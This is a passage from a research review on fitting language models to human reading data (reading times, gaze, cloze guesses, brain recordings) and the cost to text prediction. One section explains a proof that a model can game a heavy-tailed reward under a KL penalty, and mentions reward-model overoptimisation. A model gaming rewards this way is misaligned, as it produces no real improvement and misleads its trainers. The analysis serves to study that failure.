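Every combination was more accurate than the reward model without gaze, with relative gains of 2.1 to 9.2 percent on OpenAssistant and 3.4 to 17.0 percent on HelpSteer2. The smaller gains are uncertain because the test sets contain only 416 and 364 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. On HelpSteer2, the models without gaze were barely better than chance. On a third benchmark, RewardBench, the Mistral model's accuracy rose from 41.2 to 60.5 percent, but 41.2 percent is worse than chance.

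The estimated gaze depends only on the text, so it contains no information about how people reacted to these particular answers. It may help because the gaze networks learned from real readers which words readers attend to most. The improvement could also come from the extra layers that process the features, and a test with shuffled gaze estimates would help distinguish these explanations.

Adding an input differs from changing the target because the model can ignore an input. Let *x* be the text and *g* the gaze features. On the training data,

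lowest possible error using *x* and *g* ≤ lowest possible error using *x* alone

since a model can always give *g* a weight of zero. Useless features can still cause overfitting and raise the error on new data, but nothing in the objective rewards the model for using them. In reading-time training, by contrast, the objective rewards a better match to the human data whatever happens to text prediction.

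Researchers had used gaze in this supporting role for years. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list earlier work on sentiment analysis, sarcasm detection and finding names in text, some of which used scanpaths, the order in which the eyes visit words. Gains on such tasks show that gaze can help with a particular task, but not that a language model's own probabilities could be made to match gaze without losing general ability. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also didn't train a language model with their improved reward models, so any effect on general ability is unknown, and a more accurate reward model can still be overoptimised.

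### Guesses at the next word

In a cloze task, people guess the next word of an unfinished sentence. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) gives the example "He hated bees and feared encountering a". A word's cloze probability is the share of people who give that word.

Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy (2020), in *Cloze Distillation*, trained a language model on such guesses. They used the Provo Corpus, for which 470 people had guessed the next word at 2,689 points in the text, with about 40 guesses at each point. Their model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that had first been trained on roughly 100 million words of Wikipedia. The objective combines two losses:

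loss = *α* × KL(people's guesses ‖ model) + (1 − *α*) × surprisal of the actual next word

With *α* = 0 the training is ordinary text prediction, and with *α* = 1 the model learns only from the guesses. Eisape and colleagues tried 21 values of *α* and always tested the model on a paragraph it had not been trained on.

The fit to gaze durations improved as *α* increased, but it was significantly better than the original model's only for values of about 0.65 and above. The surprisals also became more closely correlated with word frequency, because people tend to guess common words. Some of the improvement may therefore come from frequency. When the regression included word frequency and length, the fit was better than the original model's for only some values of *α*.

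Text prediction did not get worse for most values of *α*. Average surprisal on Provo fell slightly from 8.58 bits before training, most clearly at intermediate values. Eisape and colleagues consider the change insignificant because it is smaller than the standard deviation across paragraphs. Paragraphs differ greatly in difficulty, so this test can miss small changes that comparing the two models paragraph by paragraph could detect.

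Guesses and reading times both reflect what people expect, but only training on reading times raised perplexity. One reason is that guesses give more information about the alternatives. After "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still", the actual next word was "blocked", which only 7 percent of people guessed. But 79 percent of the guesses were verbs, and the most common were "closed" and "covered". A model can learn from these guesses what kind of word belongs there, whereas a reading time is a single number for the word that appeared.

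People's guesses also determine how large the model's probabilities should be, which reading-time fit does not. If 7 percent of people guess a word, the KL term is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of 7 percent.

The text-prediction term limits the cost as well. If both losses use the same logarithm, the best solution is a weighted average:

model's probability = *α* × readers' probability + (1 − *α*) × probability in the text

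With *α* = 0.5, the best compromise in the earlier three-word example is halfway between the text and the readers, and it raises the perplexity of a perfect predictor only from 2.23 to 2.28.

The LSTM was a much weaker predictor than GPT-2 large, which had an average surprisal of 6.11 bits on the same text, almost 2.5 bits lower. A weak model can learn a lot from people's guesses that a stronger one has already learned, so the result may not carry over to GPT-2, let alone to current models.

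### Choices in psychology experiments

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict what people do in psychology experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) wrote out 160 experiments as text, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The experiments include gambles, memory tests and games in which players learn which option pays best. Training scored the model only on its predictions of the participants' responses, not of the surrounding instructions. It left the original weights fixed and changed only added weights, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number.

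For people whose data were not used in training, the average surprisal of a response fell from 0.58 nats for the original Llama to 0.44 nats after training. The typical probability of the response a person gave therefore rose from 56 to 64 percent. The gains carried over to a familiar task with a new story, a game with an extra option, and logical reasoning, all of which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

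Centaur also became better at accounting for response times, although it was trained only on choices. Under Hick's law, people take longer to respond when their choice is more uncertain, so Binz and colleagues regressed response times on each model's uncertainty. The regressions explained 58 percent of the variance with Centaur, compared with 40 percent with the original Llama. These percentages include variance explained by differences between individuals and experiments, so uncertainty alone explains less.

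Centaur appears to have kept its general ability. Binz and colleagues report that its scores on machine learning benchmarks stayed stable and in some cases improved. This fits its training task. Predicting a participant's response is ordinary text prediction on an unusual kind of text, so a model can learn it without changing its predictions for newspaper articles. However, stable benchmark scores do not guarantee that perplexity on such articles stayed the same.

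The main criticism of Centaur concerns how to interpret its success. Binz and colleagues present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour indicates that a model shares the mechanisms of human cognition, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) discusses the wider problem of treating prediction as explanation in cognitive science. Cotterell raised a similar doubt about models trained on reading times. Even a model that keeps all its general abilities and predicts people well can be a poor explanation of how they think.

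### Preferences and instructions

The idea that aligning models with humans can reduce their general ability is best known from preference training. InstructGPT's scores fell on some public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation from French, and OpenAI's researchers called this an alignment tax. They added a text-prediction term to the training objective, which made the drops smaller but did not remove all of them.

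Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, measured text prediction and reading-time fit in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Developers had trained the tuned versions further on examples of instructions and good answers, in some cases followed by preference training. The table shows perplexity per word and the fit of surprisal to reading times (higher is better) before and after tuning.

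| Model | Perplexity, Dundee | Fit, Dundee | Perplexity, Natural Stories | Fit, Natural Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76 → 153 | 10.3 → 9.0 | 45 → 64 | 6.4 → 7.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75 → 123 | 9.4 → 9.1 | 42 → 56 | 5.4 → 5.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78 → 112 | 8.2 → 8.7 | 38 → 52 | 4.5 → 5.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 98 → 132 | 9.1 → 11.2 | 50 → 63 | 7.6 → 8.5 |
| Falcon 40B | 78 → 93 | 8.5 → 9.1 | 41 → 47 | 5.4 → 5.5 |
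| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 (version 2) | 80 → 73 | 9.9 → 9.4 | 45 → 38 | 6.5 → 5.3 |
| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 (version 3) | 80 → 84 | 9.9 → 8.9 | 45 → 44 | 6.5 → 5.8 |

Perplexity rose for every Llama 2 and Falcon model on both datasets, by 0.13 to 0.70 nats per word. Garden-path training raised it by 0.29 to 0.71 nats per token. These figures are not directly comparable, because a word can contain several tokens, but increases of roughly this size are not unique to training on reading times.

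Instruction-tuned models are nevertheless much better than base models at following requests, and usually at solving problems. So perplexity can rise without a loss of general ability. The case against reading-time training is stronger because the models trained this way also tended to do worse on BLiMP and LAMBADA, and no other ability improved to make up for it.

The models in the table date from 2023 or earlier. Developers have changed their methods since, so current models may lose more general ability or less.

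### When human measures disagree

If all human measures reflected the same underlying similarity to people, training a model on one should improve its results on the others. Instruction tuning is a convenient test of this because it trains models to respond as people want.

Tuning's effect on reading-time fit is inconsistent. In the table, the fit of surprisal improved in eight of the ten comparisons with Llama 2 and Falcon, and declined in all four with GPT-3.5. Kuribayashi and colleagues also tested two kinds of entropy, which measure a model's uncertainty before it sees the word, and their fit declined more often than it improved. Over all 34 comparisons, the fit improved in 15 and declined in 19, so the paper's summary is correct that tuned models are "often worse", but it omits how often they are better.

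Another of their findings is more consistent. In 32 of the 34 comparisons, the tuned model fit reading times worse than would be expected of a base model with the same perplexity. The base models showed the usual inverse scaling, in which fit improves as perplexity rises. Instruction tuning evidently makes text prediction worse without bringing that improvement in fit.

Kuribayashi and colleagues tried to use prompts to recover the tuned models' fit to reading times. Asking for a grammatically simple continuation improved the fit, but small base models still fit better.

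*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared how well 8 base models and 17 instruction-tuned versions, from the T5 and LLaMA families, predict reading times and brain recordings. Tuning improved predictions of fMRI recordings by 6.2 percent on average, although some of the larger models gained little or nothing. For half of the tuned models, the correlation between surprisal and reading times stayed the same or got worse.

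The choice of text does not explain the difference, because both the reading times and one set of brain recordings came from Natural Stories, and the improvement on those recordings was 8.0 percent. But the two measures use different parts of the model. Reading times are compared with its output probabilities, while a regression predicts the brain recordings from the internal states of whichever layer works best. Tuning could make these states more informative without making the probabilities more humanlike.

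In *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) avoided this problem by using surprisal for both measures. The N400 is a change in scalp voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger for words that fit the context poorly. They compared N400 recordings from nine studies and reading times from four datasets with the surprisals of Pythia models at different points in training.

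| Training stage | Fit to reading times | Fit to the N400 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 billion tokens | Improves with more training | Poor, with no change |
| After 2 billion tokens | Worsens with more training and larger models | Improves with more training and larger models |

The same improvements in text prediction thus bring a model closer to one human measure and further from another. Michaelov and Bergen point out that models mainly learn simple next-word prediction in the first stage and then get better at producing text that makes sense. They suggest that reading times depend more on surface statistics, while the N400 depends more on meaning.

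This means that how much general ability a model loses in training may depend on which human measure it is trained to match. A model trained to match the N400 might lose less of its ability to predict text than one trained to match reading times. But Michaelov and Bergen only compared existing models and did not train any to match the N400.

### What separates the costly cases

The table compares the experiments by what the training changed and how researchers checked the result.

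| Human measure | What has to match people | Objective includes text prediction | Tests of ability | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading times | Next-word probabilities | No | Perplexity, BLiMP, LAMBADA | Original model | Worse |
| Brain recordings, speech models | A separate output | No | Speech tasks | Original model, shuffled recordings | Mostly better |
| Brain recordings, text models | A separate output | Yes | Classifiers on internal states | Original model, shuffled recordings | Better in four of six cases |
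| Estimated gaze | Nothing (extra input) | No | Choosing the preferred answer | Same model without gaze | Better |
| Next-word guesses | Next-word probabilities | Yes | Surprisal on Provo | Original model, training on text alone | About the same |
| Choices in experiments | Probabilities of responses | Only for the responses | Benchmarks | Original model | Same or better |
| Instructions and preferences | Probabilities of answers | Sometimes | Perplexity, benchmarks | Base model | Text prediction usually worse, many tasks better |

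The losses in text prediction appear where training changes the model's output probabilities to serve another goal. The experiment on next-word guesses changed those probabilities without causing a loss, but its objective also included a term for text prediction. InstructGPT is the most direct evidence that such a term matters, because OpenAI's researchers trained versions with and without it.

The effect on general ability may depend on which human measure is used. Aw and colleagues found that models that predict text better also tend to predict fMRI recordings better (the correlation with prediction loss was −0.54), so training on brain data may change a model in ways that suit text prediction. Among models the size of GPT-2 and larger, those that predict text better generally predict reading times worse.

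These explanations are plausible but not firmly established, because no experiment has varied one factor while holding the others constant. The closest match is between brain-tuning and reading-time training on GPT-2 small, but even these differ in their human data, objective and tests. Kiegeland and colleagues measured how much worse the model's probabilities had become, while Merlin and Toneva measured what a classifier could still find in the model's internal states. A model trained on reading times might still do well on a classifier test, because its internal states could retain knowledge that its probabilities no longer reflect.

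## Can a model match reading times and still predict text well?

A language model can do both if it uses separate sets of probabilities for matching reading times and predicting text. Surprisals from its inner layers often fit reading times better than those from its final layer, and calculating them leaves its final predictions unchanged. Making a single set of probabilities serve both purposes is harder. A KL penalty limits how much text prediction worsens, but it also reduces the gain in reading-time fit. Changes to a model's memory have improved both only in small models, and not reliably. A few other remedies would be easy to try, but no published study appears to have tested them on reading times.

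### Training with a KL penalty

When Kiegeland and colleagues gave the penalty more weight, perplexity rose less, but fit also improved less. The table gives the gain in fit without the penalty and with the strongest penalty, averaged over all three sizes of GPT-2.

| Training and test sentences | No penalty | Weight of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| From the same collection | 45% | 26% |
| From different collections | 16% | 13% |
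| All 27 combinations | 26% | 17% |

With the penalty, the gains shrank in all nine cases where a model was trained and tested on the same collection. The largest, for GPT-2 large on ZuCo, fell from 81 to 35 percent. But the gains grew in seven of the 18 cases where a model was tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on. GPT-2 large trained on ZuCo, for example, went from a 2 percent gain on Provo to 11 percent. The penalty therefore seems to have removed mainly the gains that were specific to one collection.

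The penalty also made training more stable. For GPT-2 large trained on Dundee and tested on Provo, the standard error across random seeds fell from 0.37 to 0.03 hundredths of a nat. This fits the suspicion that unstable training caused some of the damage to the larger model.

With the penalty, accuracy on BLiMP still fell, though less than without it. Generated text remained more repetitive than the original models' in all nine cases where the training and test sentences came from the same collection, and in five of those it was more repetitive than without the penalty. In text from GPT-2 small trained on Dundee, the share of distinct words was 82.5 percent before training, 81.1 percent after training without the penalty and 76.6 percent with it. The surprisal of the generated words also varied less than before training in eight of the nine cases. Kiegeland and colleagues suggest that matching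 reading times might lead a model to spread information more evenly, but repetition could also reduce this variation, since repeated words are easy to predict.

### The trade-off behind the penalty

The weight *λ* is the reduction in prediction error, in squared milliseconds, that offsets one nat of divergence. Improving the fit by 0.003 nats lowers a mean squared error of 4,000 by about 24. At a weight of 500, that improvement offsets at most 24/500, or 0.048 nats of divergence. At a weight of 5, it offsets up to 4.8 nats, so the penalty hardly restricts the model.

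For small changes, one can work out how the gain and the divergence depend on the price. Let *s* be the size of the change to the model. The reward grows in proportion to *s*, while the divergence grows with its square, because it starts at its minimum of zero:

gain in reward = *gs*, divergence = ½*hs*²

Here *g* and *h* are constants. Maximising *gs* − ½*λhs*² gives *s* = *g*/(*λh*), and therefore

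gain in reward = *g*²/(*λh*), divergence = *g*²/(2*λ*²*h*)

Doubling the penalty on divergence from the original model halves the improvement in fit to reading times but cuts the divergence to a quarter. The first improvements therefore require little divergence, and later ones require more. If the original model already predicted the text as well as it could, the loss in text prediction would follow the same pattern.

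Real training only approximates this, since it stops after 2,500 weight updates and the changes need not be small. Still, with the strongest penalty, the models kept about two thirds of the average gain. Kiegeland and colleagues plot perplexity without giving exact numbers, so it is unclear how much of the loss in text prediction the penalty prevented.

Changing the penalty's weight lets a researcher trade text prediction for a better fit to reading times, or the reverse. Improving both would require changing something other than the weight.

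### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely in preference training. Like El-Mhamdi and Hoang, they treat the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error has a tail heavier than exponential, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and giving answers that are no better on average. It does this by very occasionally giving an answer whose reward vastly exceeds its true quality.

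The table shows an example in which errors above some threshold *t* were originally very rare, and the trained model produces them with probability 1/*t*. The last two columns show the KL divergence in nats, first in the direction usual in preference training and then in the direction Kiegeland and colleagues use.

| Original chance of an error above *t* | *t* | Rise in average reward | KL(trained ‖ original) | KL(original ‖ trained) |
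|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t*⁻³ (heavy tail) | 100 | 1.5 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| *t*⁻³ (heavy tail) | 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.0017 | 0.0001 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 100 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.010 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

With a heavy tail, the usual penalty shrinks towards zero as the errors become more extreme, while the reward stays just as high. With a light tail, the penalty for the same strategy stays at about one nat. The reversed penalty is close to zero in both cases, so it would give even less protection.

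The reading-time reward does not meet the conditions for this failure. It is a negated squared error, so it can't exceed zero. It also can't fall without limit, because the regression can always set the coefficient for surprisal to zero and predict as well as it would from word length and frequency alone. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure. The reading texts are also fixed, so a model can't raise its reward by occasionally writing something extreme.

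That rules out only the most dramatic failure. Kwa and colleagues also proved that with light tails and no upper limit on quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided the error is independent of quality. They suspect that dependence between the two explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in preference training, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. Independence is doubtful for reading times too, since surprisals can absorb the effects of word length. The penalty limits such changes, but it doesn't separate them from a better match to readers' expectations.

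### Reading the signal from inside the model

A Transformer processes each word in a series of layers and normally predicts from the last one. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, also calculated surprisals from the earlier layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the internal state of an earlier layer, so that every layer yields its own probability for each word.

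The 21 models tested come from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and have 14 million to 66 billion parameters. The table shows the fit by depth in the network, and a higher number means a better fit. Values are comparable only within a row.

| Human measure | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, Dundee | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
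| Gaze duration, ZuCo | 34.8 | 35.4 | 32.0 | 23.1 | 9.8 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| Gaze duration, filler sentences | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 12.0 |

In the Maze task, people choose which of two words continues the sentence, so they take longer than in ordinary reading. The last layers fit these times best, while earlier layers mostly fit gaze durations and self-paced reading times better. The filler sentences, which come from an earlier experiment, are an exception to this pattern. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers correspond to fast, shallow processing and later layers to slower, richer processing.

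The inner layers of large models fit human data as well as or better than those of small models. Inverse scaling may therefore come largely from using only the last layer.

On Dundee, the second fifth of the models' layers fits reading times 70 percent better than the last fifth. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Dundee improved the fit by 33 to 55 percent, depending on the model's size. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the layer comparison includes much larger models, whose last layers fit reading times especially badly, and because the regressions differ.

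Taking probabilities from an early layer changes no weights, so the model predicts text exactly as well as before. Suppose an early layer gives a word a probability of 1/8 and the last layer gives it 1/2. A psychologist can use the early layer's surprisal of 3 bits to predict the reading time, while someone predicting text uses the last layer's 1 bit. The network contains more than one set of predictions, but the two goals still conflict because the early layer's probabilities are usually worse at predicting the text.

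The best layer also depends on the text. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites evidence that shallow layers better capture ordinary reading, while deeper layers better capture difficulty in hard constructions. A layer chosen because it fits reading times on newspaper articles might therefore be a poor choice for garden-path sentences.

#### Other internal signals

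A regression can also predict reading times from a layer's entire internal state, which has 2,048 numbers in mGPT. In *Probing for Reading Times*, early layers' states outperformed surprisal mainly in English. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, a single number such as surprisal was often as good as the whole state or better. Adding surprisal to the state often gave better predictions than the state alone. Part of the advantage of whole states may come from having more numbers to fit, since other researchers have found that untrained networks of the same size reproduce much of it.

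Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, asked whether it matters when a prediction takes shape within the network. For each word they calculated a resolution depth, which is the average position of the changes in its surprisal from layer to layer, weighted by the size of each change. Suppose a network has four layers and a word's surprisal goes from 12 bits at the input to 6, 4, 3 and 3. The changes are 6, 2, 1 and 0, centred at depths of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so

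depth = (6 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.375 + 1 × 0.625) / 9 = 0.24

Another word might start at 12 bits and then go to 12, 11, 9 and 3. It ends with the same surprisal but has a depth of 0.76.

Across eight English datasets and ten models, people read words with greater depth more slowly than equally surprising words that the model resolved at an earlier layer. The effect was very small. Depth improved the prediction of reading times by 0.00026 nats per word, compared with an average of about 0.003 nats from fine-tuning without a penalty, although Riccio and Maturo controlled for many more variables when they measured the effect of depth. The gain varied between datasets, and the average was no longer significant when they treated the datasets as a sample of all possible ones (p = 0.37). Depth predicted reading times better than a control with shuffled layers on seven of the eight datasets.

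Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, also has internal signals that help predict reading times. It updates its memory in steps of varying size, and it keeps less of the old memory when the step is larger. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) found in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* that the step sizes in one layer explained 22 percent of the variance in self-paced reading times for Natural Stories, about as much as GPT-2's surprisal (21 percent). Most of this overlaps with what other predictors explain. In a smaller Mamba model, adding the best layer's step sizes to a regression that already included surprisal, word length and frequency raised the variance explained only from about 53 to 54 percent.

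### Changing how the model remembers

Another approach is to build a human limitation into the network. De Varda and Marelli (2024), in *Locally Biased Transformers Better Align with Human Reading Times*, changed the attention of a trained GPT-2 so that recent words counted for more. This generally improved the fit to human data but made text prediction worse.

Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, tested whether including the bias from the start of training helps. They used a small Pythia-style model with two layers and about two billion tokens of training text, and compared De Varda and Marelli's bias with ALiBi, which subtracts from each attention score a constant times the distance to the earlier word. The word's weight therefore decays exponentially with distance, at a rate that differs between attention heads.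 A word ten positions back keeps about 8 percent of its weight in the head with the steepest decay and 96 percent in the one with the gentlest.

The table shows the total gain in log-likelihood over six collections of reading times. The model without any bias scored 2,149.

| Bias | Added after training | Present during training |
|---|---|---|
| De Varda and Marelli's | 2,131 | 2,115 |
| ALiBi | 2,088 | 2,553 |

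Only using ALiBi during training clearly helped, and it also lowered perplexity. The mixture of decay rates mattered. The best model with the same rate in every head scored 2,288. Clark and colleagues found that heads with steep decay attended more to grammatically related words nearby, while heads with gentler decay were relatively more useful for linking a pronoun to an earlier noun.

The ALiBi result is the clearest case of a change that improved both text prediction and reading-time fit. About 60 percent of the gain in fit came from GECO, the detective novel, and the fit to Dundee barely changed. The model was also small enough that better text prediction usually improves the fit anyway, as it did among the other models in the study. The result therefore doesn't show that ALiBi would help a larger model in which the two goals conflict. Even in small models, memory decay doesn't always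 help, since Thamma and Heilbron's version improved text prediction but worsened the fit.

#### A wider comparison

Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, compared several memory limits in models with two or four layers, trained on 10 million words, 100 million words or two billion tokens. Besides ALiBi, they tested three kinds of limit:

- N-gram windows, which let each layer look back only two, three or five positions.
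- A forgetting gate, which gives every word a value between 0 and 1. The model multiplies its attention to an earlier word by the values of the words since then. If those are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the attention falls to 41 percent before rescaling.
- Stick-breaking attention, in which words that receive a lot of attention leave less for the words before them.

None of the variants fitted reading times significantly better than an ordinary Transformer in any of the six settings, and the n-gram windows were significantly worse in all six. This counts somewhat against the view that reading times mostly reflect two- or three-word statistics, although information can still travel beyond one window through several layers. Either the forgetting gate or stick-breaking attention ranked first in five of the six settings, so what comes between two words may matter more than the distance between them.

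ALiBi did worse than the ordinary Transformer in every two-layer setting. One of these, with two billion tokens, closely resembles the setting in which Clark and colleagues found an improvement. The studies differ in several details. For instance, Bu and colleagues trained on the text ten times over and included the previous word's reading time in their regression. If such details can reverse the result, ALiBi is not yet a reliable fix.

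Among these small models, those with lower perplexity again fit reading times better (a correlation of −0.92). In a follow-up run on 10 million words, the forgetting gate also raised BLiMP accuracy from about 55 to 63 percent and the fit from 439 to 478, so a memory limit does not have to improve one at the expense of the other.

Bu and colleagues tried changing the strength of the limit during training. Gradually relaxing the forgetting gate gave the best BLiMP scores, but keeping it constant fit reading times better. They doubt that one Transformer can model both how people learn grammar and how they read.

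Researchers also have to choose built-in limits before training and can't easily add them to an existing large model. None of the memory limits in these comparisons has been tested at the scale where better text prediction worsens the fit to reading times.

### Remedies still to be tested on reading times

#### Mixing in ordinary text prediction

The most direct remedy is to also reward the model for predicting text, by adding the training term that OpenAI's researchers used for InstructGPT. Neither experiment that trained GPT-2 to match reading times included such a term, and no published study appears to have tried it since.

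In the four-word example without the text term, adding one bit of surprisal to each word separately changes the reward by −6.5, +84.5, −149.5 and +71.5, so training makes the second and fourth words less probable. If the text term covers the same four words and its weight *γ* is 400 squared milliseconds per bit, it subtracts 100 from each value, giving −106.5, −15.5, −249.5 and −28.5. Training then makes every word more probable, the third one fastest. With *γ* at 100, the second and fourth words would still become less probable, but more slowly than without the term.

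Unlike the KL penalty, this term does not discourage changes that improve on GPT-2's predictions. It can also use text very different from the reading data, and so protect abilities that the reading data don't exercise. It can't remove a real difference between what readers expect and what writers write, so training would still involve a compromise between the two.

#### Small add-on weights

Researchers can keep the original weights fixed and train a small number of added ones, as Binz and colleagues did for Centaur. A common method adds the product of two narrow tables to a large table of weights. For a 768 by 768 table, two 768 by 8 tables contain 12,288 numbers, about 2 percent of the original 589,824.

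Training only added weights limits how the model can change, which might reduce forgetting. The bigger advantage is that switching them off restores the original model exactly. While they are on, the same probabilities still have to both match reading times and predict text. Centaur's stable benchmark scores are encouraging, but it learned to predict choices written as text rather than reading times. No published study appears to have used add-on weights to fit a model's surprisals to reading times.

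#### Averaging old and new weights

After training, one could average each weight with its original value:

weight = (1 − *a*) × original + *a* × trained

Setting *a* to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. Values in between would give a range of compromises from a single training run, whereas the KL penalty requires a new run for each penalty weight.

If the changes are small and the original model is close to its best at predicting text, making only half of each change would again cause about a quarter of the full loss in prediction. It would keep half of the gain if the reward was still rising steadily when training stopped, or three quarters if the reward had just levelled off at a smooth peak. The changes in GPT-2 may be too large for these estimates to hold.

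Averaging the two models' probabilities is safer, but it requires running both. Because the logarithm is concave, the average surprisal of an equal mixture can't exceed the mean of the two models' average surprisals. Garden-path training raised GPT-2 small's average surprisal on Natural Stories by 0.41 nats per token, so an equal mixture with the original would raise it by at most about 0.21. No similar guarantee holds for the fit to reading times. No published work appears to have tested either kind of averaging on reading data.

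#### Keeping a separate copy

The simplest solution is to use the original model for predicting text and a trained copy for studying readers. GPT-2 small takes up only about half a gigabyte, and anyone who trains with the KL penalty already needs the original for comparison. The original doesn't need to be retested, because training the copy doesn't change it. Keeping two models doesn't help a developer who hoped that training on reading times would improve the general model.

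Keeping a separate copy also doesn't repair the trained model. If that model predicts text worse partly because of forgetting or unstable training, it has lost knowledge that human readers have, which makes it a worse model of the reader too. A psychologist who keeps a copy therefore still has a reason to train the reading-time model with a KL penalty or a text-prediction term.
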